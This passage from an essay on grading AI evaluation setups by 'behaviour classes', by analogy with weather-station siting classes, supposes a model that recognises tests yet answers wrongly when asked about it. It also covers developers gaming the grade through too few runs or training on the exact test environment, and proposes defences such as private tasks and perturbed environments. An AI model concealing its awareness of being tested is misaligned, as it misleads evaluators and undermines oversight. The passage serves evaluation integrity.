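Capability scores can stay fairly reliable despite it if the model is trying to succeed and can't reach the answers. Grading behaviour separately also keeps a realistic setup from getting credit for a good grader, or the other way round. But a behaviour class can't work quite like a siting class. A field keeps its class for up to five years, whichever thermometer is in it. The AUROC is specific to one model in one environment, so a new model could move the same setup from class 2 to class 4.

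The setup's grade also depends on the model's own answers. If the model could recognise tests but gave wrong answers when asked, the AUROC would be low and the setup would get a better class than it deserved. Reading the model's internal activity can partly check for this, but outside testers often can't do that. Behaviour classes 1 and 2 would therefore be most reliable when the tester can examine the model's internals.

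### Designing for the grade

Little money depends on the siting class of a village weather station, whereas AI companies compete on test scores. If class 1 became a selling point, some companies would look for the easiest way to get it.

If class 2 asked only for "no significant difference" between floor and ceiling, a company could qualify by running the test just once at each, because noise could hide a real difference. The minimum of five runs makes this harder, and class 1 gives companies a reason to measure more precisely.

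A company could also train its model in the exact environment that the class requires, which would raise the score without making the model equally useful elsewhere. One defence is to test models on data that their developers haven't seen, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that does this. The programme starts with models that interpret images and text, so it doesn't yet help with coding agents.

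Secrecy conflicts with good site records, because outsiders can't inspect an unpublished environment. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders for open data and protection against contamination, but it is hard to provide both in full. A tester could publish the resource limits and grading rules but keep the tasks private. The tester could also make small changes to the environment in each round, such as moving files or rewording instructions, and release the details after publishing the scores. A model that had only learned the standard environment would probably do worse after these changes, while one that could really repair software should do only slightly worse.
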